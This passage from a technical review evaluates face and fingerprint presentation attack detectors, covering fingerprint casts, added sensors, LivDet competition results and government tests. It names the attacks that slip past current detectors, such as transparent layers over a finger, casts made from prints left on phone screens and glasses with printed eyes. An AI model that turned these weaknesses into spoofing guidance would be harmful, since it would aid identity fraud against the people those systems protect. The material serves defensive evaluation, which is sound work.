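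Estimated images can still reduce errors, because the inequality limits what a perfect detector could extract from the colour image, and real detectors extract less. The translator was trained on many pairs of colour and infrared images. It may have learned that a faint pixel grid in colour goes with a dark face in infrared, and so turn a trace that the detector would have missed into an obvious one. Estimated images also replace the blank inputs that cause problems for fused models. CTNet, which predicts features instead of images, shows a similar benefit. In a test on WMCA with colour alone, after training on other datasets, adding the predicted features to a basic version lowered the ACER from 35.12% to 32.11%.

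Real sensors help much more than estimated data. On WMCA, FMA-Net's ACER was 0.66% with captured depth and infrared, and 5.23% when it estimated both. Real depth data cut CTNet's error on CASIA-SURF and CeFA by about three quarters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that translated images cannot fully replace captured ones. A bank should therefore test phones that have only a colour camera as colour-only devices, even if the detector's software reports three scores that agree.

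## How fingerprint detectors work

An ordinary fingerprint scanner has a single sensor, so its detector has no second data stream to compare and usually works from the same image that the comparator uses. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes the common types. Optical scanners photograph the finger, capacitive scanners measure how the skin affects the charge on an array of tiny plates, and ultrasonic scanners record the echoes of a sound pulse. Each produces a greyscale image of the ridges. At the usual resolution of 500 dots per inch, neighbouring ridges are about eight pixels, or 0.4 mm, apart.

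### What separates a finger from a cast

Sweat pores line the ridges of a living fingertip and appear in the print as tiny gaps in the ridge lines. Their sweat changes the print while the finger rests on the scanner, and the skin stretches when the finger presses or twists. A cast of a finger copies the ridge lines, but it doesn't sweat, may lose the pores, and may stretch more or less than skin. Making the cast can also leave rough ridge edges, cracks, air bubbles or missing pieces of ridge. None of these signs is decisive, because real fingers can be dry, oily or dirty.

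Other sensors look for signs of life in the finger as a whole, and *A comprehensive survey of fingerprint presentation attack detection* (2021) describes their limits. Normal skin temperature lies between 26 and 37 °C, but cold weather and poor circulation force designers to accept a wider range, which helps attackers. An odour sensor had an equal error rate of 7.48%, and some casts produced the same response as skin. An attacker who wears a thin cast over a fingertip still has a real pulse and blood pressure, so the detector must also establish that the ridges belong to the living finger.

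### Casts made with and without the owner's help

Researchers make many of their test casts from clean impressions that the finger's owner provides. An attacker usually has to start from a print left on an object or document. The 2026 survey describes criminals who copied fingerprints from registry papers and used them to withdraw money through India's Aadhaar-enabled Payment System.

A print left on a surface has less detail than a direct impression of the finger, so casts made from it might be easier to detect. Results from LivDet, a series of fingerprint liveness competitions, partly support this. *Fingerprint Spoof Buster* (Chugh, Cao and Jain, 2017) tested a detector on two scanners that appear in both the 2011 and 2013 datasets. Its average errors on the two scanners were 1.24% and 2.45% for the 2011 data, where the casts were made with the finger owner's cooperation. They were 0.20%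 and 0.30% for the 2013 data, where the casts were made from prints left on a surface.

LivDet 2021 gave a different result. Its test set included casts made from prints left on phone screens, while its training set contained only cooperative casts. Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2025), in *Improving fingerprint presentation attack detection*, list these APCERs at a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Cooperative casts | Casts from traces |
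|---|---|---|
| BSIF, a texture descriptor | 19.27% | 53.29% |
| Small convolutional network | 13.41% | 82.76% |
| MEGVII, the competition winner | 2.72% | 13.62% |
| PADUnk21, with hand-designed features | about 37% | 18.41% |

Three of the four detectors accepted many more of the casts made from traces, but PADUnk21 accepted fewer. How hard a cast is to detect therefore depends on the detector and its training data as well as on the quality of the cast.

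### From texture descriptors to patches around minutiae

Early software detectors used texture descriptors such as the local binary pattern. BSIF works similarly but applies a set of filters to the image, records whether each response is positive or negative, and counts the resulting codes. Chugh and colleagues list average errors between 5.7% and 11.1% for four descriptors on LivDet 2011. A convolutional network that received the whole fingerprint had an error of 4.5%.

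Whole images can be too large for the network. One LivDet scanner produces images of 640 by 480 pixels, but the network needs 227 by 227. Shrinking the image reduces the distance between ridges from eight pixels to about three in one direction and four in the other, which leaves few pixels to show pores or rough edges. It also distorts the ridges, because the two directions shrink by different amounts.

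Fingerprint Spoof Buster keeps the detail by examining small patches around minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. Comparators use minutiae to recognise fingers. They are also good places to look for a cast, because a crack or air bubble can interrupt a ridge and create a false minutia. The detector works as follows:

1. Software brings the image to 500 dots per inch and finds the minutiae, on average 46 in a real print and 50 in a fake one. For each, it records the position and the direction of the ridge.
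2. It cuts out a square around every minutia and rotates it so that the ridge always points the same way. It then keeps the central 96 by 96 pixels, about 5 mm across. The original square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, so that rotation leaves no empty corners.
3. A network called MobileNet, with 4.24 million parameters, gives each patch a spoofness score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. High scores indicate a fake, the reverse of a liveness score.
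4. The detector averages the scores of all $k$ patches and compares the result with a threshold chosen on the training data:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i$$

One fingerprint supplies about 48 training examples instead of one, so Chugh and colleagues could train the network from scratch. They compared it with the winner of LivDet 2015, a network that used whole images:

| LivDet 2015, average of four scanners | Competition winner | Spoof Buster |
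|---|---|---|
| Real fingers rejected | 4.78% | 1.02% |
| Casts of known materials accepted | 3.48% | 0.64% |
| Casts of new materials accepted | 5.72% | 1.48% |
| Casts accepted when 1% of real fingers are rejected | 13.24% | 0.96% |

Patches around minutiae reduced the average error by 78%, compared with 33% for a similar number cut from random places. *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, a 2018 follow-up, reports that Spoof Buster also exceeded a US government research programme's target of detecting 97.0% of attacks while rejecting 0.2% of real fingers.

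Averaging patch scores can hide a cast that covers only part of the finger, just as it can hide disguise glasses on a face, so Spoof Buster also shows the operator a map of the suspicious patches.

Relying on minutiae can also leave a detector unable to process some real fingers. According to Micheletto and colleagues, Spoof Buster rejected only 1.02% of real fingers on LivDet 2021 but could not process another 8.39%. A system that counts these failures as rejections would turn away more than 9% of real users.

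### Examining unclear ridges more closely

Many fingerprints are clear in one region and smudged in another. Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* that detectors rely mostly on the clear regions. They extracted the regions that an earlier detector, PADRD-Net, had largely ignored. PADRD-Net classified these with only 57.39% accuracy, but reached 85.17% after retraining on such regions, so the ignored regions do contain usable evidence.

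Their own detector, CFM-Net, first measures how clear the ridges are. It applies 90 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes running in one direction and spaced like fingerprint ridges. The directions are two degrees apart. The software converts the responses at each spot into probabilities that add up to 1, and subtracts the nine largest from 1:

$$D = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{9} p_{(j)}$$

In a clear region, a few neighbouring directions have most of the probability. If the nine largest probabilities add up to 0.95, the difficulty $D$ is 0.05. If all 90 directions are equally probable, the nine add up to 0.10 and $D$ is 0.90. Using nine directions instead of one keeps $D$ low around a minutia, where clear ridges change direction abruptly.

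The network's first layers process the whole fingerprint. Before each of the three stages that follow, a mask removes the easier regions. The mask's threshold rises each time, so only the hardest regions go through all three stages. The network then joins the features from every stage.

A separate module tries to reconstruct the ridge directions from the detector's features. Training reverses the module's gradient, as FMA-Net does with its discriminator, so the detector learns features that contain less information about whose finger it is.

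The LivDet 2021 results combine two scanners and both kinds of cast:

| Detector | BPCER at an APCER of 1% | APCER at a BPCER of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| CFM-Net without either addition | 34.36% | 29.61% |
| With the cascade only | 19.27% | 16.30% |
| With identity removal only | 15.87% | 19.95% |
| Full CFM-Net | 14.60% | 11.09% |
| PADRD-Net | 20.39% | 12.88% |
| FPAD-SupCon | 16.22% | 16.64% |

Both additions help, and the full detector has the lowest error in each column, though it beats the best earlier detector by less than two percentage points. The gain is larger on unclear prints. Where the average difficulty was at least 0.15, CFM-Net rejected 42.25% of real fingers at an APCER of 1%, while PADRD-Net rejected 77.46%.

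CFM-Net had the lowest ACER on only one of the four combinations of scanner and cast. On the Dermalog scanner, its ACER for casts made from traces was 8.98%, compared with 2.62% for FPAD-SupCon. An overall BPCER of 14.60% also means refusing about one real user in seven, which few phone owners would accept.

On the Green Bit scanner, Fei and colleagues report an ACER of 15.89% for Spoof Buster on casts made from traces, while Micheletto and colleagues report 0.72%. In Micheletto and colleagues' comparison, Spoof Buster and another detector each have the same APCER for both kinds of cast, so the figures may contain a copying error. Differences in training, or in how prints without usable minutiae were treated, could also contribute to the gap.

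### Light, laser speckle and tomography

Additional sensors can capture information that is missing from a greyscale print. A multispectral scanner photographs the finger under several colours of light, which skin and the materials used to cast fake fingers reflect differently. Short-wave infrared is especially useful, as it is for faces, because the water in skin absorbs it. A near-infrared lamp behind the finger reveals its blood vessels, because haemoglobin absorbs the light.

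A laser can reveal the movement of the blood. Laser light reflected from a rough surface reaches the camera by slightly different paths, so the waves reinforce each other at some pixels and cancel at others. The result is a grainy pattern called speckle, which stays still if the object does. Moving blood cells keep changing the paths, so the grains flicker, and a camera with a long enough exposure records a blur. The contrast $K$ measures how grainy a small area is:

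$$K = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the brightness and $\mu$ is its mean. If the camera averages $N$ unrelated patterns during one exposure, the contrast falls by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. For example, if the contrast is 0.8 when nothing moves, averaging four patterns lowers it to 0.4. The drop is smaller in a real finger, because the outer skin contains no blood and its speckle hardly changes. A trembling hand also blurs the pattern, so blur alone doesn't prove blood flow.

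Optical coherence tomography records a depth profile of the finger. The scanner splits a beam of light, sends one part into the finger and the other to a mirror, and recombines the reflections. The reflections interfere only if both parts have travelled nearly the same distance, so the scanner can measure how deep each reflection came from, down to about 3 mm. The profile can show skin layers, sweat glands and the boundary between a thin cast and the finger below.

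An early method by Cheng and Larin, which the 2021 survey describes, tests how similar the brightness $x_i$ at one depth is to the brightness at a slightly greater depth. For a shift of one step and a mean brightness $\bar{x}$, the autocorrelation is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_{i+1} - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

If light fades evenly inside a uniform cast, giving 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, then $R = 40/60 \approx 0.67$. An irregular profile from layered skin, such as 8, 3, 3, 8, 7, 2, 2, 7, 5, gives $R = -5/52 \approx -0.1$. The method relies on skin being irregular and casts being uniform, so a cast with several layers could make it less reliable.

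### Combining the added signals

Spinoulas, Mirzaalian and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Modal Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, compared four kinds of image: visible and near-infrared light from the front, short-wave infrared from the front, laser speckle, and near-infrared light from behind. The finger rests over a slit while two cameras record it from about 35 cm away. The team built two copies of the device and collected data at two sites:

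| | University of Southern California | Applied Physics Laboratory, Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| People | 355 | 672 |
| Real-finger recordings | 3,596 | 10,359 |
| Attack recordings | 2,615 | 1,085 |
| Attack species | 58 | 12 |

The detector uses early fusion. Software crops the same part of the finger from every image, resizes each crop to 160 by 80 pixels, and stacks the results. With all four signals, the stack has 24 channels. A small convolutional network turns the stack into a map of attack scores and averages them. Spinoulas and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of the four signals.

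At the Maryland site, most participants also used an ordinary fingerprint scanner. Laser speckle alone and light from behind alone were no better than the scanner's images for detecting fakes, but every other signal and combination was better, especially when the threshold rejected very few real fingers. Spinoulas and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the captured data rather than the network, and that it justifies the extra cost.

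The comparison only partly supports this, because the ordinary images went through the same network as the others. That network reached 97.11% accuracy on LivDet 2015, while Spoof Buster had reached 99.03%. A detector designed for ordinary prints might therefore have narrowed the gap.

Many casts differed from real fingers even in average brightness across the wavelengths. Most of the hard cases were transparent layers worn over a finger, which let light through to the real skin. But minor adjustments to the device also split the real fingers into separate groups, so a network could mistake a change in the equipment for a change in the finger.

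### Fingers photographed by phone

A phone's main camera can photograph a fingertip without contact or a fingerprint scanner. But the distance, angle and lighting vary, and an attacker can present a printed or displayed image of a finger.

In *Unsupervised Fingerphoto Presentation Attack Detection With Diffusion Models*, Li, Ramachandra and colleagues (2024) train their detector only on real fingers, so they need no examples of attacks. Earlier work, such as *Anomaly Detection with Convolutional Autoencoders for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2020), used a similar idea with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and rebuild it. A network trained only on real fingers should rebuild images of them well and images of casts badly.

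Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, the type of image generator that FMA-Net uses to estimate missing images. To test a photograph, software crops the fingertip and the model reconstructs it. Another network then extracts features from the original and the reconstruction and measures how much they differ. If the difference is too large, the detector reports an attack. In one test, comparing features instead of pixels lowered the error on all four attack species.

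The study also tested a transformer. A pretrained vision transformer converted each photograph into an embedding, and a one-class classifier drew a boundary around the embeddings of real fingers. The table shows the range of BPCERs across attack species, with the APCER held at 10%. All three detectors trained on real fingers from the CLARKSON dataset:

| Test attacks | Diffusion model | Transformer | Autoencoder |
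|---|---|---|---|
| CLARKSON, 4 species | 3.64–12.89% | 6.30–58.92% | 12.37–95.32% |
| HDA, 12 species | 0–9.66% | 33.84–60.44% | 8.66–91.10% |
| NTNU, 3 species | 83.00–95.90% | 76.00–89.80% | 98.30–99.80% |

The diffusion model did well on the first two datasets and failed on the third, which came from a different capture setup. Training on real fingers from both CLARKSON and NTNU reduced its error on NTNU to between 24.67% and 31.36%, but raised it on CLARKSON to between 12.46% and 40.21%.

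The good HDA result calls for caution. HDA contains no real fingers, so the test compared its attacks with real fingers from CLARKSON, and differences between the two collections may explain part of the measured success. The CLARKSON test images also come from only five people. An APCER of 10% is also too high for a payment system.

The method missed an attack when the attack image was blurred, because the model's reconstruction was equally blurred and the two matched. When light reflected off a real finger, the model reconstructed a sharper print than the photograph contained, and the method treated the difference as a sign of an attack.

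### Comparing a print with its owner's enrolled prints

The detectors described so far don't take into account who is trying to log in. But a phone already holds recordings of its owner's fingers from enrolment, and Micheletto and colleagues use these in an add-on for existing detectors. The add-on relies on the finding that embeddings from the same real finger tend to lie close together, while those of casts usually lie elsewhere.

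The add-on also needs a reference collection of real prints and casts from other people. For each new print, it answers three questions with a 1 or a 0:

- Is the closest embedding a real print of the same finger, when the search covers that finger's enrolled prints and the reference collection?
- Is it a real print from another of the owner's fingers, when the search covers those fingers and the reference collection?
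- Is it a real print when the search covers the reference collection alone?

The answers form a three-digit code, and a table assigns a decision to each code. In one example, only 0.86% of samples with the code 000 were real, so the table classifies all samples with that code as attacks. Of the samples with the code 001, 84.54% were real. Classifying them all as real would be less accurate than using the original detector, which classified 92.75% of them correctly, so the add-on keeps the detector's decision for that code.

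The next table shows LivDet 2021 results with reference prints from LivDet 2019. The APCERs without the add-on are those given earlier for the two kinds of cast.

| Detector with add-on | APCER, cooperative casts | APCER, casts from traces | BPCER, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSIF | 6.14% | 24.02% | 4.49%, 0.59% |
| Small convolutional network | 3.62% | 78.09% | 9.66%, 5.22% |
| MEGVII | 0.20% | 8.78% | 0.05%, 0.05% |
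| PADUnk21 | 0.73% | 5.16% | 1.46%, 3.27% |

Changing BSIF's threshold alone could not have produced this improvement. Lowering the threshold until BSIF rejected only 0.59% of real fingers would have raised its APCER on cooperative casts to 62.8%, compared with 6.14% with the add-on. But the reference collection also supplies labelled casts that were not available to the original detector, so the owner's prints may not account for the whole gain. The results also varied with the reference collection. With a different one, MEGVII's APCER on LivDet 2017 rose from 0.88% to 2.60%, while its BPCER fell from 2.24% to 0.35%.

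The add-on needs a claimed identity, so it suits phone unlocking better than a search for an unknown person. It also can't prevent all the false rejections that detection adds. In a simulation without attacks, the complete system rejected fewer genuine users with the add-on than with the original detector, but still more than the comparator alone.

### What software and added sensors cost

Software can work with scanners already in use. Spoof Buster takes about 100 milliseconds per print on a graphics card, and Micheletto and colleagues' add-on adds 0.25 to 1.52 milliseconds. MEGVII's embeddings take up only 128 bytes each, so a phone can store many of them. The main burden is collecting casts and retraining as new materials appear. Software can't recover evidence the scanner didn't record.

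Added sensors record some of that evidence, but they make the device larger and more expensive. Spinoulas and colleagues' device needs two cameras, a laser and lamps on both sides of the finger, and takes 131 illuminated images of each finger. Laser speckle also requires the finger to stay still for a series of images. The 2026 survey also describes tomography sensors as expensive.

Spinoulas and colleagues argue that separate sensors for recognition and attack detection are safer, because an attacker has to fool both at once. They note that every major type of fingerprint scanner has accepted casts of at least one material. Their argument is strongest when a cast must have different properties to fool each sensor, such as the right ridges for one and the right infrared reflection for the other. It is weaker against a transparent layer, which can carry the victim's ridges while the attacker's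 finger supplies the blood flow and much of the reflected light. For a border gate, short-wave infrared is better supported by evidence than speckle alone. A phone maker can add the enrolled-print check without changing the hardware.

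## Why detectors fail on unfamiliar attacks, devices and people

A detector learns whatever separates the real and fake recordings in its training data, including accidental cues such as the noise of one camera, the wall behind the attacker or the dots of one printer. If such a cue separates the recordings better than a real sign of an attack, the network will come to depend on it. In this invented example, a developer made all the training attacks with a single printer:

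| Cue | Real faces that have it | Prints from the training printer | Prints from another printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot pattern | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| Flat shading around the nose | 10% | 80% | 80% |

A detector that looks only for dots has an APCER and a BPCER of 2% on this printer. One that looks only for flat shading has an APCER of 20% and a BPCER of 10%, so training favours the dots. When an attacker uses another printer, the dot detector accepts 98% of the prints, while the shading detector still accepts 20%. Testing on new recordings doesn't reveal this weakness if the prints in them come from the same printer.

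A new device can cause the opposite error, where the network rejects real users. This can happen if the network has learned to associate unusual noise or blur with attacks and the new camera produces its own kind of noise.

In the 2021 fingerprint competition, detectors probably missed some attacks because their training data lacked the relevant cue. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average APCER of the three best entries rose from 4.75% in 2019 to 27.02% in 2021. Casts from prints left on phone screens account for part of the rise, but the 2021 average was still 17.13% on ordinary casts. The 2021 training set lacked a family of casting materials that the 2017 and 2019 sets had included. One mixture appeared in both the 2019 and 2021 tests, and the 2021 entries missed it far more often, which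 the review attributes to the gap in the training data. Different detectors entered each year, so the comparison isn't controlled. However, the second-hardest material of 2021 also belonged to the missing family, while materials similar to those in the training set caused fewer errors.

### Leaving one species out of training

To imitate an unknown attack, researchers remove one species from the training data and test the detector on that species and on real faces. Gao and colleagues list the results of such leave-one-out tests for nine detectors on WMCA, with seven kinds of attack removed in turn. These are the ACERs of six detectors on four of those attacks:

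| Detector | Known attacks | Print | Replay | Flexible mask | Glasses | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PixBiS | 1.80% | 0.10% | 3.70% | 49.70% | 16.00% | 10.54% |
| MCCNN-OCCL-GMM | 3.30% | 30.00% | 31.40% | 22.80% | 50.00% | 22.74% |
| Cross-modal focal loss | 1.70% | 0.70% | 1.00% | 12.40% | 33.50% | 7.66% |
| Plain transformer | 2.71% | 0.00% | 1.44% | 11.95% | 18.02% | 5.74% |
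| CPL-CLIP | 0.79% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.37% | 13.28% | 2.17% |
| FMA-Net | 0.66% | 0.00% | 2.32% | 0.37% | 5.42% | 1.21% |

A detector that always gives the same answer has an ACER of 50%, so two of these detectors were practically useless against one attack species each, although both did well on known attacks.

Eight of the nine detectors had an ACER of 0.7% or less on unknown prints, but their training data still included paper masks and screens, which share a print's material or its flat surface. Nothing else in WMCA closely resembles glasses with printed eyes, which leave most of the face uncovered. When these glasses were the unknown attack, the ACER ranged from 5.42% to 50%. A leave-one-out result therefore depends on how similar the removed species is to those that remain, and a new attack may resemble none of them.

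Glasses alone contribute 1.90 percentage points of CPL-CLIP's mean of 2.17%. On the other six attacks, CPL-CLIP averages 0.32% and FMA-Net 0.51%, so FMA-Net's lead comes entirely from glasses. For a bank, the figures for the worst attack species, 13.28% for CPL-CLIP and 5.42% for FMA-Net, matter more than the means.

### What extra streams change

Gao and colleagues list similar results for PADISI-Face, with nine species removed one at a time. In the names, E means that distances between embeddings are measured in ordinary flat (Euclidean) space, and H means that they are measured in a curved space called hyperbolic.

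| Detector | Streams | Known attacks | Eye disguise | Partial paper glasses | Silicone mask | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Colour | 0.28% | 22.33% | 41.18% | 3.99% | 8.93% |
| ViT-H-H | Colour | 0.14% | 18.04% | 10.17% | 5.14% | 5.16% |
| ViT-E-H | Colour, depth | 0.14% | 20.54% | 9.50% | 5.14% | 4.98% |
| ViT-E-H | Colour, infrared | 0.28% | 22.23% | 5.49% | 3.31% | 4.84% |
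| MC-PixBiS-E-H | Colour, depth | 0.14% | 1.35% | 18.45% | 0.41% | 3.15% |
| MC-PixBiS-E-H | Colour, infrared | 0.00% | 3.01% | 23.13% | 0.41% | 4.14% |
| CoOp | All three | 0.71% | 13.17% | 0.17% | 12.32% | 4.26% |
| FMA-Net | All three | 0.14% | 12.99% | 0.00% | 7.58% | 3.17% |

ViT, a transformer that uses only colour, is nearly perfect on known attacks, but its ACER is 41.18% on partial paper glasses. The detectors with all three streams almost eliminate that error. However, ViT-H-H cuts it to 10.17% without any extra sensor, and MC-PixBiS-E-H, which uses two streams, does worse than ViT-H-H. The three-stream detectors also start from CLIP, whose pretraining may explain part of their success. The table doesn't compare the same detector with and without the extra streams, so we can't tell from it how much the sensors contribute.

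For eye disguises, the network's design seems to matter more than the choice of sensors. The transformers without CLIP have errors of 18% or more whichever streams they use, while MC-PixBiS-E-H stays at about 3% or below.

FMA-Net and MC-PixBiS-E-H with depth have almost the same mean error, 3.17% and 3.15%, but an attacker would choose an eye disguise against FMA-Net and paper glasses against MC-PixBiS-E-H.

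Switching to a different dataset changes the cameras, people, lighting and attacks at once. When ViT-E-H was trained on PADISI-Face using colour and depth data, its ACER on that dataset's known attacks was 0.14%. When it was trained on WMCA instead, its ACER on PADISI-Face was 8.50%. When it was trained on PADISI-Face and tested on WMCA, its ACER was 12.05%.

### ScreenSpoof and the 2025 fingerprint competition

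The organisers of earlier LivDet competitions supplied training data, but in 2025 Orrù and colleagues supplied none. Entrants chose their own data and declared their sources, so that no one could tune a detector to the competition's recordings.

The tests for contact scanners again included "consensual" subsets, made up of casts taken with the owner's cooperation, and "ScreenSpoof" subsets, made up of casts from prints left on phone screens. The organisers class ScreenSpoof as semi-consensual, although people touch their phones all day without thinking that they are giving away a fingerprint.

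Three contact systems took part in Challenge 1, which tests the detector together with a comparator. Their overall APCERs were 16.4% for UNIFESP, 27.3% for jiiov and 96.2% for Derm C, a system from the scanner manufacturer Dermalog. Challenge 2 tested the detector and its embeddings without a comparator. The next table averages the APCERs over the two scanners:

| System | Consensual, Challenge 1 | Consensual, Challenge 2 | ScreenSpoof, Challenge 1 | ScreenSpoof, Challenge 2 |
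|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 11.7% | 11.8% | 21.2% | 20.7% |
| jiiov | 6.7% | 6.9% | 47.9% | 47.5% |
| Derm C | 98.2% | 2.2% | 94.1% | 48.9% |

The overall 27.3% for jiiov averages two very different results. While jiiov stopped most consensual casts, it accepted nearly half of the ScreenSpoof casts. UNIFESP did better on ScreenSpoof, although its training data ended with the 2017 competition, before ScreenSpoof existed. It also rejected more real fingers, 7.5% compared with 1.3% for jiiov, so a stricter threshold may explain some of the difference.

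The results of the two challenges are similar for UNIFESP and jiiov but contradictory for Derm C. Swapped labels can't be the cause, because Derm C accepted about 99% of real fingers in both challenges. Poor calibration is more plausible. At the competition's fixed threshold of 50, a program that scores real fingers 90 and casts 60 would accept everything, even though a threshold of 75 would separate them perfectly. The Challenge 1 version may have been miscalibrated in this way, or its output may have been faulty. The 96.2% is therefore poor evidence that Derm C can't recognise unfamiliar casts. The 48.9% on ScreenSpoof is better evidence, because the same version detected nearly all consensual casts.

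Accuracy figures can mislead here too. In Challenge 1, three of every five comparisons used a real finger, so Derm C achieved 60.9% accuracy by accepting almost everything. A complete system should reject four of every five comparisons, because the finger is either a cast or someone else's. UNIFESP's complete system therefore had an accuracy of 79.9%, even though it rejected 99.7% of the genuine comparisons.

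ScreenSpoof casts are sometimes easier to detect than consensual casts. In *LivDet2023* (2023), which used the same model of Green Bit scanner, an earlier jiiov entry accepted 28.56% of consensual casts and 4.81% of ScreenSpoof casts. Two years later, ScreenSpoof casts had the higher acceptance rate. Both the detector and the materials had changed by then, so a ranking of attack methods from one competition may not hold in the next.

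### A phone the detector had not seen

The 2025 competition also had a track for fingers photographed by phone. Its only entry was Derm CL, which Dermalog had trained on images from some of the test phones:

| Phone | Accuracy | Real fingers rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7 | 96.81% | 1.35% | 3.41% |
| iPhone X | 95.95% | 0.84% | 4.37% |
| Galaxy S7 | 99.83% | 0.00% | 0.55% |
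| Huawei P20 Pro | 56.46% | 93.47% | 0.12% |

The Huawei phone was new to the detector, and the error rates show that the detector rejected nearly every image from it. The detector's accuracy was still close to 50%, because 828 of the 1,548 images showed attacks. Rejecting every image would have given 53.5% accuracy. This failure would not have helped an attacker, but hardly any owner of such a phone could have logged in.

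*LivDet2023* had already tested unfamiliar scanners. Entrants received real prints and casts from two scanners, but only real prints from two others, whose makes the organisers kept secret. The average APCER in Challenge 1 was 14.91% on the familiar scanners and 39.58% on the unfamiliar ones. The type of cast may also have contributed to this gap, because the tests on unfamiliar scanners contained only ScreenSpoof casts, whereas those on familiar scanners also included consensual ones.

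### Training a detector to ignore the scanner

Machine-learning researchers call each set of conditions, such as a certain scanner or dataset, a domain. Domain generalisation means training a detector on several domains so that it also works on a new one, without using any data from the new domain. One common method removes information about the domain from the embeddings.

Steven Grosz, Tarang Chugh and Anil Jain tried this for fingerprints in 2020, in *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, which begins its title with the same words as the 2018 follow-up to Spoof Buster. They attached a second network, the adversary, to Spoof Buster. From the embedding of each print, the adversary estimates the probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_m$ that the print came from each of $m$ scanners. The detector's image layers train with the loss

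$$L = L_{class} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \ln q_i$$

where $L_{class}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy for "real" or "fake" and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. If the adversary is certain of the scanner, the sum is 0. If it considers three scanners equally likely, the sum is $\ln(1/3)$, or about −1.1. The image layers can therefore lower their loss by producing embeddings that reveal nothing about the scanner.

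Grosz and colleagues trained on three of the four scanners in LivDet 2015, tested on the fourth and rotated the scanners. The figures are the shares of casts detected when the detector rejects 0.2% of real fingers:

| Training method | Familiar scanners | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Spoof Buster alone | 92.44% | 40.00% |
| With adversary | 93.81% | 39.78% |
| With 200 images from the new scanner | 90.25% | 83.00% |
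| With 200 images and synthetic ones | 86.98% | 88.36% |
| With 200 images, synthetic ones and adversary | 90.13% | 92.94% |

The adversary alone didn't help, and it is the only addition in the table that counts as domain generalisation, because the others use images from the new scanner. The 40.00% is an average over four scanners. Spoof Buster detected over 70% of the casts on two of them, but 10.76% on the third and 3.33% on the fourth.

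Most of the improvement came from 100 real and 100 fake prints recorded on the new scanner. A manufacturer can reasonably collect these before selling a device, but needing them makes "agnostic" in the paper's full title too strong. Grosz and colleagues also varied the number of prints in a test with one of the scanners. With 250 real and 250 fake prints, a model that simply had them added to its training data detected 95.29% of the casts, compared with 93.04% for the full method. Collecting more prints may be a better use of time for developers who can do so easily.

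The full method's results also varied on other data. It raised the share of casts detected from 0.60% to 88.60% on a scanner that works on a different optical principle, but only from 4.63% to 36.47% on LivDet 2017. Even on familiar scanners, it detected only 38.50% in LivDet 2017, so it nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners but still missed most attacks.

The winning system of the *LivDet2023* competition also aimed to keep information about the scanner out of its features, and it did better, classifying 97.54% of all prints correctly. Its developers trained it only on the two scanners for which the organisers had supplied casts. Results for faces are weaker. MMDG, the detector that suppresses uncertain patches, had an average error of 19.25% on datasets it was not trained on.

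### Synthetic attacks and training on real users alone

The synthetic images in the 2020 study came from style transfer. A network separates the ridge pattern of a print from its texture, then combines the ridges of one print with the texture of another. From a few hundred prints, the network can generate a large training set that looks as if it came from the new scanner.

Developers can also transfer textures between the casting materials they have, to fill the gaps between them. Grosz and colleagues cite two earlier results on the same collection of 12 materials. A method that chose a representative set of materials for training detected 75.24% of casts made from unknown materials, and one that transferred textures between known materials detected 91.78%. Both figures were again measured at a threshold that rejects 0.2% of real fingers.

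The improvement is large, but blending known textures can produce only intermediate textures, so it cannot reproduce a material with an entirely new property. This may be why synthetic data help more with new scanners, from which a developer can obtain samples, than they can be expected to with new attacks.

The diffusion-based fingerphoto detector uses one-class training, which in principle avoids the problem of unknown attacks. But a real finger can also look different on an unfamiliar device, as that detector's failure on a new capture setup showed. A good cast may also differ less from a real finger than real fingers differ from each other.

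Results so far are poor. Among the studies that Grosz and colleagues list, a one-class detector built from generative networks detected 49.80% of casts while rejecting 0.2% of real fingers. In Challenge 2 of *LivDet2023*, the average APCER was close to 50% on the scanners for which entrants had received only real prints. This is better than the coin toss to which the organisers compare it, because a coin toss would also reject half of the real fingers, while the entries had an acceptable BPCER. The entries could also learn from casts recorded on the other scanners, so the result is more a measure of how little that knowledge carried over to a new device than of how well one-class detection works.

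### Government tests of commercial face detectors

Academic tests usually cover research models. The best public evidence on products comes from government laboratories, which don't sell detectors and use attacks the vendors didn't choose.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the first large test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The test covered passive software, which examines an ordinary image or video without asking the user to do anything. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, NIST tested 82 algorithms and found that combining several of them improved performance.

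Results varied greatly with the type of attack. One vendor's algorithm had an APCER near zero for prints and replays, the same trade publication reports in *ID R&D claims leadership among extremely accurate leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. In that test, only three algorithms kept the share of rejected real users below 5%, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, which calls higher rates unworkable in a product. Vendors supplied both accounts, so they highlight the best performers.

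Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes the most recent results, which come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a test for the US Department of Homeland Security. The test included 12 passive systems and six active ones, which ask the user to do something, such as turn their head. Eight of the passive systems kept their BPCER within the department's limit, but only one did so for APCER, and two of the others came close. Three of the active systems met the limit for APCER.

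| System | APCER | BPCER | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 s to run |
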